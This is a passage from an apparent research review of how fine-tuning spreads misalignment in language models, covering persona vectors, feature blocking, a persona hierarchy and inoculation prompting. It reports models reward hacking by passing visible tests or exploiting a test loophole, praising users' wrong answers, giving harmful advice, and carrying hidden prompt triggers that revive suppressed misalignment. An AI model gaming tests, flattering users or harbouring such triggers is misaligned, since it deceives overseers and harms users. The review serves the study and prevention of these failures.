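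In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive the version for language models. The error becomes the gap between the model's token probabilities and the tokens in the demonstration, and the single inner product becomes a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. They first illustrate the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where a training step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images of other digits, such as 9s, and hardly affects images that look different. They suggest that some hallucinations arise in the same way, when the model answers one question with a phrase or fact it learned as part of the answer to another.

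### A model with three features

A toy model shows the effect of repeated training steps. Its output is a weighted sum of three features, and training changes only the weights, which start at zero. The first feature is active on every request for advice, the second only on medical requests and the third only on financial ones. A medical prompt has the feature values (3, 1, 0) and a finance prompt has (3, 0, 1). An output of 1 stands for harmful advice and 0 for ordinary advice.

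In this model, the gradient for a prompt is its list of feature values. The inner product of the medical and finance prompts is 3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 9, and the inner product of the medical prompt with itself is 10. Every step of training on the medical prompt therefore raises the finance output nine tenths as much as it raises the medical output. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves the weights to (0.15, 0.05, 0), which gives 0.5 on the medical prompt and 0.45 on the finance prompt. Further steps bring the weights to (0.3, 0.1, 0), where the outputs are 1 and 0.9, so the model now gives harmful financial advice even though it was never trained on any.

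The weights (0, 1, 0) would also give 1 on the medical prompt, and they would leave the finance output at zero. Training doesn't reach them because every step moves the weights in the direction (3, 1, 0). These steps lead instead to the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit the medical prompt.

| Solution | Weights | Medical output | Finance output | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
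| Smallest that fits the medical prompt | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Purely medical | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest that also keeps finance at 0 | about (0.16, 0.53, −0.47) | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |

How far the behavior spreads depends on the strength of the shared feature. The finance output would end at 0.5 if the feature's value on both prompts were 1 instead of 3, and it would not change if the value were zero.

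Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied the same contrast in language models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to a summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, the generally misaligned solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. The toy model has a counterpart for each. The broad solution is more efficient because it gets more output from weights of a given size. With a squared length of 0.1, the broad weights produce an output of 1 on the medical prompt, while purely medical weights would produce only 0.32. The broad solution is also more stable, because a random disturbance one tenth as long as the weights can change its medical output by at most 0.1, compared with up to 0.32 for the purely medical solution. If training includes even a slight penalty on the size of the weights, a model that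 starts at the purely medical solution will drift toward the broad one.

A developer who wants the narrow behavior can add the finance prompt to the training set with a target of 0. Training then reaches the third solution in the table, but slowly, because the average of the two outputs approaches its target 19 times as fast as the difference between them does. With small steps, the finance output first climbs to about 0.4 and then falls toward zero. A developer who stopped early would therefore find harmful advice in both fields, even though half the examples trained the model not to give it in finance.

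### Where the toy model breaks down

The features in the toy model never change. In a language model, training also alters the layers that compute the features, so two prompts that had little in common at the start may have more in common later. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) points out that the gradient overlaps can change during training, and that they stay almost constant only in suitably prepared, very wide networks with very small learning rates. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, and they report experiments that support this. A developer can also keep the features nearly fixed by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

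Training also takes many steps, and the first may not be representative of the rest. Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf measured the first step directly in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. For each prompt in a set unrelated to the training data, Nadaf calculated the difference between the log-probabilities of a misaligned answer and an aligned one under Qwen2.5-14B. The inner product of this difference's gradient with the first training step predicts how far that step will push the model toward the misaligned answer.

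In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, a first training step on insecure code pushed the model harder in the misaligned direction than a first step on the same code with an educational purpose. The explanation from intent predicts this, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets had in common. Ordinary harmless chat overlapped with the misaligned direction slightly more than insecure code did, so most of the overlap came from something that all real training text shares, which Nadaf could not identify.

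The first-step measurement correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far each group of prompts had moved by later checkpoints, up to step 375. But it mostly identifies which prompts are easy to move, whatever the data, and it would not have ranked the datasets correctly by their visible effects. When the trained models answered freely, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. In three finished models that other researchers had made misaligned with bad advice, the total weight change overlapped with the misaligned direction five to seven times less than a first step on insecure code did.

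Nadaf also found that training on bad financial advice moved medical prompts toward misaligned answers by 51 units of log-probability, while training on bad medical advice moved financial prompts by only 11. An inner product is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference by itself. The difference could come from different errors on the two datasets or from changes in the features during training, but the formula for one step isn't enough to determine which.

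### Personas before fine-tuning

The toy model assumes that a strong shared feature exists. According to the persona explanation, this feature is the language model's representation of the speaker's character. A writer who gives reckless medical advice is likely to be reckless about money too, so representing recklessness once and using that representation for every topic helps a model predict text. If this is right, the representation should exist before any fine-tuning.

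In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors in saved checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. A persona vector is an activation vector that represents a trait, and researchers usually find one by comparing text that shows the trait with text that shows its opposite. A model that has only been pretrained does not reliably follow instructions to act evil, so the team described a character named Alex who intends to cause harm and had the model continue the text, for instance after Alex finds a neighbor's wallet. They kept the continuations that a judge model rated as both evil and coherent, averaged the model's activations on them, and subtracted the average for a harmless Alex. They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humor.

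Persona vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can only find them once the model can write coherent text. Not every trait appeared that early, and humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The vectors also kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 would mean the same direction. Even so, vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model.

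This is good evidence that chat training keeps persona directions from pretraining, though the effects were modest. In a comparison of ways to extract the evil vector, steering raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, from below 2. The main results also held in Apertus-8B, another open model, except that evil vectors from before the 13-trillion-token point in its pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

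Fine-tuning may not use a direction that already exists in a model. To test whether it does, Nadaf found persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before training a misaligned copy. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this separately in four fields, including code, and summarized each field's differences with four directions. The overlap between fields was 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

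Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations throughout training. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These are the strongest results in favor of reuse, but they have two gaps. The directions came from a chat model, so they could be partly a product of its later training. More seriously, removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. The experiment shows that this model could not become broadly misaligned without these directions, but without them it may have been unable to portray a reckless speaker of any kind. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training,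 about a third of the misalignment went away.

### A shared direction, or neighboring ones

If bad advice in every field strengthens the same persona, models trained on different fields should change in the same way. According to Nadaf's summary, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that separately trained models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. Nadaf measured the agreement between three models, each trained on bad advice in one field (medicine, finance or sports), and got 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of the same form.

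*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared the weight changes from fine-tuning small models on unrelated texts. The changes used some of the same directions, with overlaps of 0.10 to 0.22, but as a whole they had cosine similarities of only 0.001 to 0.006. Fine-tuning seems to favor certain directions whatever the data, so shared directions do not by themselves show a shared mechanism. The figure of 0.90 is far too high to dismiss for this reason, but a comparison with models trained on harmless advice would have been more informative than one with random changes.

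Another account relies on overlap between feature directions instead of a persona. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) apply it to emergent misalignment in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. According to a summary by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared the training data with a harmful direction and concluded that the shared geometry pushes the model's answers toward harm. For example, if the directions for "risky investment" and "cruelty" have a cosine similarity of 0.2, moving the activations ten units along the first also moves them two units along the second, even if no character in the pretraining text combined the two traits.

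The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If geometry is responsible, training should spread to the traits whose directions lie closest to the trained one, whether or not the traits make sense together. If a persona is responsible, training should spread to the traits that tend to occur with the trained one in people or characters. Such traits may also have neighboring directions, which makes the accounts hard to separate. The planted acacia preference is a rare case that separates them, because steering toward owls brought it out even without any overlap between the two directions.

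### Blocking the features that control misalignment

In the toy model, holding the shared weight at zero would force training to find the purely medical solution. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried the equivalent in Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained a misaligned copy on bad financial advice. A search much like the OpenAI team's then gave them 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the copy. Then they started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss:

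total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (average over tokens of Σ max(0, z_new − z_old)²).

Here z_new is a feature's activation in the model during training, z_old is its activation in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers the features that rise with misalignment, and the sign is reversed for those that fall. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the harmful direction, so the model can change freely in other ways.

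Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the 20 features from financial advice to constrain training in six fields. On average, misaligned answers outside the training field fell by 93%, while the bad advice the models were trained to give became only about 4% less frequent. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

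This is better evidence for the toy model than Nadaf's experiment, because the narrow behavior remained. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but ordinary training doesn't produce that result. The transfer from finance to the other fields also suggests that training on bad advice about different topics strengthens some of the same features.

Training can also cause misalignment through features other than these 20. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. It still returned when they froze all the layers after the one with the blocked features. They searched that same layer again and found other features that could now control misalignment, and blocking both sets kept the rate lower. It is as if the medical and finance prompts in the toy model shared a second, weaker feature, which training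 changed once the first was blocked.

Pushing against a persona during training can even increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), whose results Nadaf reports, steered a seven-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction while fine-tuning it, and its misalignment rate rose from 24% to 51%. They ran each condition only once. They attribute the increase to the optimizer compensating for the steering by pushing the model harder in the opposite direction.

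### Forgetting

A rival explanation is that the model loses some of its earlier safety training, rather than having anything new strengthened. Neural networks often get worse at old tasks when they train on new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) treats emergent misalignment as an instance of it. On this view, the pretrained model could already give the harmful answers, and safety training only made them unlikely.

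If so, a misaligned model should resemble the model from before safety training and do badly on the same questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared the two models question by question. The average correlation between the models' harmlessness scores was 0.30, both on a set of 1,414 general questions and on a set of 320 about harmful topics. The correlation was statistically significant in three of five models on the first set and six of seven on the second. The misaligned model therefore somewhat resembles the earlier one, but most of the variation between questions comes from something else.

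Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues have more direct evidence that forgetting is not the full explanation. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. It had no refusal training to forget, although it could still have forgotten the considerate manner it picked up while learning to be helpful.

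Nadaf's comparison of bad and harmless data addresses this second possibility. Nadaf trained one copy of the model on bad data from four fields and another on the same amount of equally varied harmless data. The first gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the second 1.0%. Forgetting caused by fine-tuning in general should have affected both copies. It may still explain milder effects, such as the slight misalignment that followed training on upvoted chemistry answers.

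The two explanations are also partly compatible. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that OLMo-3 became harder to steer toward evil and sycophancy mainly during preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons of better and worse answers, though the directions for these traits remained. If fine-tuning weakened the effects of that stage, an old persona would grow stronger through forgetting, which would be evidence for both explanations.

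### Whether "persona" names a mechanism

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues object that the persona account may be "more high level and correlational than mechanistic". A model that gives cruel answers in many settings has a cruel persona by definition, so the label does not explain why it gives them. Training might just make harmful tokens that were already common in pretraining text more probable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who rely on the concept of a persona, call it imprecise because researchers use "persona", "trait", "character" and "role" interchangeably. Rao and colleagues add that evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment is limited.

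The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose in *Where is the Mind?* that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that determine which of many existing chains of computation a model uses. They argue that training on insecure code can hardly have taught a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the model must already have been able to produce that answer, and training made it accessible. They also describe a possible mechanism, in which a LoRA learns to add nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the prompt. If that vector points along a persona direction, fine-tuning has the same effect as steering the model permanently.

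Their account makes testable claims. One is that personas vary along a small number of dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 characters and compared the average activations. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. A stronger claim is that models settle into distinct personas with boundaries between them. Beckmann and Butlin say the evidence for this is only partial.

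How to forecast the effect of training depends on which of these claims hold. If fine-tuning on narrow data mostly adds a constant vector, a developer who could estimate that vector beforehand could simulate the training by steering. If personas are also distinct, a few examples might have little effect until there are enough to switch the model from one persona to another, and a forecast that scales smoothly with the size of the vector would miss the jump.

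### Traces left by uniform training data

The evidence for a constant vector comes from models trained on unusually uniform data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models, some trained on bad advice and others on false facts, a word-guessing game or number lists from a cat-loving teacher model. They ran each model and its original version on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the training data, yet the difference revealed the data's subject. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

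They also gave these differences to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained on. It identified at least the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can lower its loss by always favoring finance, since the training data never penalizes this. As evidence, they report that removing the constant shift from three models trained on false facts made all three worse at predicting their training data and two better at predicting ordinary text.

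Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. Adding 4,000 unrelated documents to 40,000 about a false fact reduced the trace substantially, and adding 80,000 brought the steered text close to normal. But the models also learned the false facts less well, with the largest drop in Llama 3.2 1B. Minder and colleagues tested this only with false facts, so their results don't show whether mixing would also shrink the shift in models trained on bad advice.

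In the toy model, this is a shared feature that is active on every prompt and means only "this is text". Such a feature could explain some of the broad changes in behavior in the persona experiments, especially where every training answer was harmful and nothing in the data showed the model when to behave normally. Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, and they warn that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for models trained that way. A forecasting method that relies on detecting a constant shift might therefore do well on research datasets and fail on the mixed data that developers normally use.

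## How the prompt used in training limits the spread

In many of the persona experiments, every training example began with the same text, usually a system prompt. A model can fit such data by changing its answers everywhere or only where that text appears, and the training loss can be equally low either way because every example contains the text. In the toy model, the fixed text would be one more feature, active on every training prompt but on few later ones. Any part of the change tied to that feature would not affect prompts without the text. Tests that always include the training prompt will not reveal this limit. For example, they would not have shown that the abstention disappeared when its instruction was removed.

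### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that ChatGPT learned with one system prompt but also showed without it. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described a playful, nerdy mentor. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded answers that suited this personality, but only when the prompt was present. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. As mentions of these words increased in samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

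The levels were very different even though the proportion was the same. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other traffic. Mentions without the Nerdy prompt were still common enough for users and staff to notice.

The creature words also spread through training data. OpenAI reused answers written by its models as demonstrations, and later found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. The fine-tuning data could explain this rise, so the rise is weak evidence that a reward under one prompt changes behavior under others. Comparing samples with and without the prompt during training gives better evidence.

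### The persona hierarchy model

Zhao and colleagues propose a persona hierarchy model to explain why some trained behaviors appear only under the training prompt while others spread to other prompts. The default persona is the helpful assistant that a chat model plays when it has no system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this persona to a direction in activation space and finds that certain kinds of conversation can move a model away from it. In the hierarchy, the default persona influences answers under every prompt, while "local" personas appear only under particular prompts. The effects of training should therefore spread to other contexts if it changes the default persona, but not if it changes a local one.

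A fine-tuned default can persist under a contrary instruction. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When they then used a system prompt to instruct it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

They measure how closely a behavior stays with its training prompt by its narrowness:

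narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

The average leaves out prompts that ask for the behavior. A behavior that appears in 60% of answers under the training prompt and 10% under other prompts has a narrowness of 50 points. A low score doesn't always mean the behavior spread to other prompts, because a model that never learned it also scores about zero.

To forecast narrowness, they ran the untrained model on 10,000 web texts under each system prompt s and averaged the activation at the last input token. They call this average, μ(s), the persona vector of the prompt. It captures everything the prompt does to that activation, unlike the persona vectors described earlier, which contrast a trait with its opposite. The distance of a prompt from the default is then

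d(s) = average over the middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(no system prompt))].

The researchers trained 120 models, one for each combination of 15 prompts, four behaviors and two base models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant" and descriptions of an angel, a journalist and a homunculus. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly about math, praising a user's wrong answers, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

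Prompts farther from the default led to narrower behavior. Averaged over the four behaviors, the Pearson correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Spearman correlations were lower (0.60 and 0.47), so a few unusual prompts may account for some of the effect. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their distance with a measure that takes less compute, such as how much a prompt's wording differs from that of an ordinary assistant prompt.

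They then tested which part of the input each behavior depended on. They replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those the original model produced on the same input (activation patching). They patched either the system prompt or the few tokens that open the assistant's answer, which are the same in every conversation. Patching the system prompt removed more of the behavior in models that had learned it narrowly, and patching the opening tokens removed more in models that had learned it broadly. In a model trained to reward hack under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the opening tokens at layer 16 reduced hacking from 72% to 46%. This fits the hierarchy but could also happen without it, since any behavior that does not depend on the system prompt would have to depend on something else in the input.

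### Moving a prompt closer to the default

Zhao and colleagues also ran an intervention, which is a stronger test than a correlation. They first trained models on one behavior without a system prompt, then on a second behavior under a persona prompt. When both stages trained the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Much of this drop was inevitable, because the first stage alone had put goblins into 46.4% of answers under other prompts. But the second stage raised that figure to 68.0%, even though it had almost no effect outside its own prompt when used alone. Goblin training also reduced the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 points to 7.4, although the two behaviors have little in common. In both cases, the first stage had moved the persona prompts closer to the default.

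In another experiment, they deliberately changed a prompt's effect on the model. They trained Qwen3-4B to continue 8,000 web texts under the playful first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt just as it would without a system prompt. For comparison, they trained other copies to continue the texts as they would under a different persona. All the copies then learned each behavior under the playful prompt. The last three columns give the resulting narrowness in points.

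| Playful prompt first trained to match | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| No system prompt | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Matching the default broadened all three behaviors most, as the hierarchy predicts, though the size of the effect varied. The distance fell by 94%, which eliminated the narrowness of reward hacking but left goblins mostly confined to their prompt. In a control that used two unrelated personas in the first stage, the distance barely changed, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9. Part of the change in sycophancy may therefore come from the extra training.

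The table also has a simpler interpretation. A model that learns to respond to the playful prompt as if it were absent is learning to ignore it, and a model that ignores a prompt cannot easily limit a behavior to conversations that use it. The distance might then measure how much a prompt affects the model's responses, whether or not the model has a hierarchy of personas. Both interpretations lead to the same forecast for these experiments.

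### Holding the default in place

If behavior spreads through the default persona, keeping that persona fixed should stop it. Zhao and colleagues do this with the penalty that tied their financial-advice model's misalignment to its code string. They call it persona-preserving regularization, and add it to the ordinary training loss:

loss = −log p(y | s, x) + KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p(· | x)).

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss under the training prompt s. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answers without a system prompt have moved from those of the original model, p₀.

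When Qwen3-4B learned reward hacking from demonstrations under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it hacked 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others. With the penalty, it hacked 74.2% of the time under the training prompt and 10.7% under others. The penalty applies only when there is no system prompt, but it also protected behavior under prompts for personas such as an angel or a noir detective. This is probably the best evidence for the hierarchy, since it suggests those contexts share something with the default. The protection was weaker in Llama, which still hacked 24.5% of the time under other prompts.

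In reinforcement learning, the penalty kept a model from learning to hack, rather than confining the hacking to one context. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let the model supply its own test function. After ordinary training with a programmer prompt, the model hacked in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade hacking. With the penalty, it hacked in at most 0.2% of answers under each of the four prompts tested, including the training prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged the model from trying the exploit, which left little hacking to reinforce.

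A standard penalty on all changes to the model's answers also eliminated hacking. Accuracy under the training prompt was 40.7% with that penalty and 44.2% with the persona penalty, compared with 38.0% before training. The results varied by several points between runs, so the persona penalty's advantage in accuracy is less certain than the drop in hacking.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also choose the training prompt to keep an unwanted trait from spreading. In inoculation prompting, each training example begins with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and the developer removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. The model later answered in English, but still often in capitals, when every training example had begun with "You always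 speak in Spanish." When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows program developed the technique independently and used it on models learning to cheat on coding tests.

The method also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic preferences. In all three cases, the models were much less misaligned when tested without that sentence.

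One proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the calculation for one training step, the side effect is proportional to the error on the training prompt. If the instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, that part of the error is small. In support of this explanation, a prompt about insecure code reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that did not mention the flaws had no such effect. In another experiment, a model first learned that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The same method worked less well with "Alice", whom the model had learned to associate with capitals.

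This account suggests that one could forecast how well a prompt will limit the spread without any fine-tuning, by giving the original model the prompt and counting how often the trait appears. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts which bring out the trait more strongly also inoculate better. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that this was a good rule of thumb but could not explain all their results.

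Their main objection is that some of the benefit does not depend on what the prompt asks for. Any fixed text can become a condition for the behavior, so removing the text at test time hides the behavior. They call this conditionalization. In several of their seven setups, training under an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed some of the traits. Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of ways restored the wanted trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted one. The results were uneven, and each condition had only one training run. In the test with Spanish and capital letters, the irrelevant prompts made both traits spread further.

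*Inoculation prompting hides misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a more controlled comparison. The comparison used Qwen2.5-14B, one dataset of bad medical advice and 41 test questions unrelated to medicine, with no added system prompt at test time.

| Text before each training example | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
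| One of three neutral facts | 14.3% |
| One of 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious sentence | 16.7% |
| No fine-tuning | 3.7% |

Neutral facts produced about two thirds of the reduction. Much of the effect therefore does not depend on asking for the trait. The malicious sentence produced a larger reduction than the facts, but its paraphrases did not, so repeating exactly the same words also seems to matter. Neither surprise nor a fixed context explains all the results in the table.

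Inoculation has also helped in more realistic training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and has begun using it to train its Claude models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the reduction in an open environment. Zhao and colleagues had less success with inoculation, as their model still exploited the coding loophole in 23% to 45% of answers, depending on the test prompt. But they measured the hacking itself, while the other two studies measured the misalignment that follows from it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* adds that suppressing a trait may not be enough, because inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim.

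### When the behavior returns

Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment conditional when it appears only if a prompt contains certain cues, and they found it repeatedly in inoculated models. They trained GPT-4.1 on the answers that fit Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler. With the training prompt restored, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. All of these tests included the formatting instruction from the training data.

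Prompts with a different meaning from the training prompt could also bring the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90% of answers in some training runs and none in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could revive it. When training used a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century, only very similar prompts revived the persona. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise finds that a negated training prompt often still brings out misalignment, with large differences between runs.

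A test of whether the training prompt brings a behavior back should include the untrained model as a control, because some prompts would bring out the behavior in any model. In *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment*, the model inoculated with the malicious sentence gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time when that sentence was restored, but the untrained model gave them 39.7% of the time with the same sentence. For the model trained with neutral facts, restoring a fact raised the rate from 0.4% to 22.6%, while the untrained model stayed at 0.2%. Facts not used in training also raised the trained model's rate, to 17.3% for one about the number of keys on a piano. An irrelevant training prompt may therefore be the riskier choice, since system prompts in real products often contain plain statements of fact.

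A malicious training prompt can also create new triggers. Dubiński and colleagues used the same malicious sentence to inoculate GPT-4.1 against insecure code, and found that the trained model was misaligned under innocent prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant." The untrained model was not misaligned under these prompts.

How the training answers were produced also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When Qwen3-32B had written the training answers, restoring the prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar prompts had no effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when its training answers included written reasoning, and 6.3% when the reasoning was removed. In reinforcement learning, models normally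 train on their own answers, with the reasoning included, which may help explain Anthropic's better results.

Training can also include contexts where the trait should not appear. *Don't Inoculate Everything (2026)* keeps the fixed inoculation prompt on examples with the unwanted trait and adds clean examples under neutral prompts, unrelated statements and direct negations of that prompt. The model then doesn't have to infer which of these contexts call for the trait, because the training data covers them.

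### Predicting which prompts are triggers

If negations can work as triggers, a prompt's wording is an unreliable guide to whether it will bring back the trained behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried predicting this from the model's activations instead. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, always with the malicious sentence as the system prompt, and tested them with 18 system prompts. The smaller model, with seven billion parameters, gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious one.

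For each test prompt, they took the activation just before the answer begins and calculated its cosine similarity to the average activation over the training examples. They compared this measure with the similarity in meaning between the two system prompts, as scored by a separate text model. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with how often a prompt brought the behavior back. The second behavior is writing in capitals, which they had inoculated against in the same way.

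| Behavior | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The result for capitals is more striking. Prompts such as "Do not write in uppercase" are worded similarly to the training prompt, but a prompt to speak like a town crier is not.

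The figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, while the text measure involved no comparable choice. They also counted all misaligned answers, including those an untrained model would give to the same prompt. A request for bad advice could therefore score high on both measures without bringing back any behavior that training had suppressed.

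### What these measures forecast

Before training, the distance that Zhao and colleagues use can help a developer choose between two system prompts for the same data. The distance does not depend on the data, so it does not predict how far a particular behavior will spread. The playful prompt had the same distance, 0.0221, for both goblins and reward hacking, but its narrowness was 61.9 points for goblins and 18.5 for reward hacking.

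In OpenAI's case, the playful prompt's large distance and high narrowness would have suggested that goblin mentions would mostly stay with Nerdy, and measured by mentions per response, they did. But OpenAI could not have predicted from these measures that the remaining mentions would be noticeable, or that later fine-tuning data would carry the habit into another model.

The distance also doesn't predict whether the model will learn the behavior or which other traits will come with it. A developer could correctly predict that the behavior will appear in few contexts and still end up with a model that is dangerous under one system prompt.

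Kwon and colleagues' similarity measure requires an already fine-tuned model, so it is closer to grade 3. It would be most useful for deciding which prompts to test before release. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting (2026)* reports a related measure for behavior that leaks out with no system prompt. The leak was larger in models whose activations had moved further along a "recklessness" direction, with Spearman correlations of 0.49 to 0.94, but each correlation is based on only six training methods.

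All these measures treat the context as a system prompt, but other cues can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. No system prompt distinguished the two kinds of recipe, so a developer would have had no training prompt to measure against the default.

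## Forecasting from the untrained model's activations

A system prompt's distance from the default doesn't depend on the data that comes with it, so developers can't use it to anticipate problems with a particular dataset. Running the data through the untrained model might reveal such problems if it gives a good estimate of the constant vector that training on uniform data seems to add.

### Adding the data's average activation

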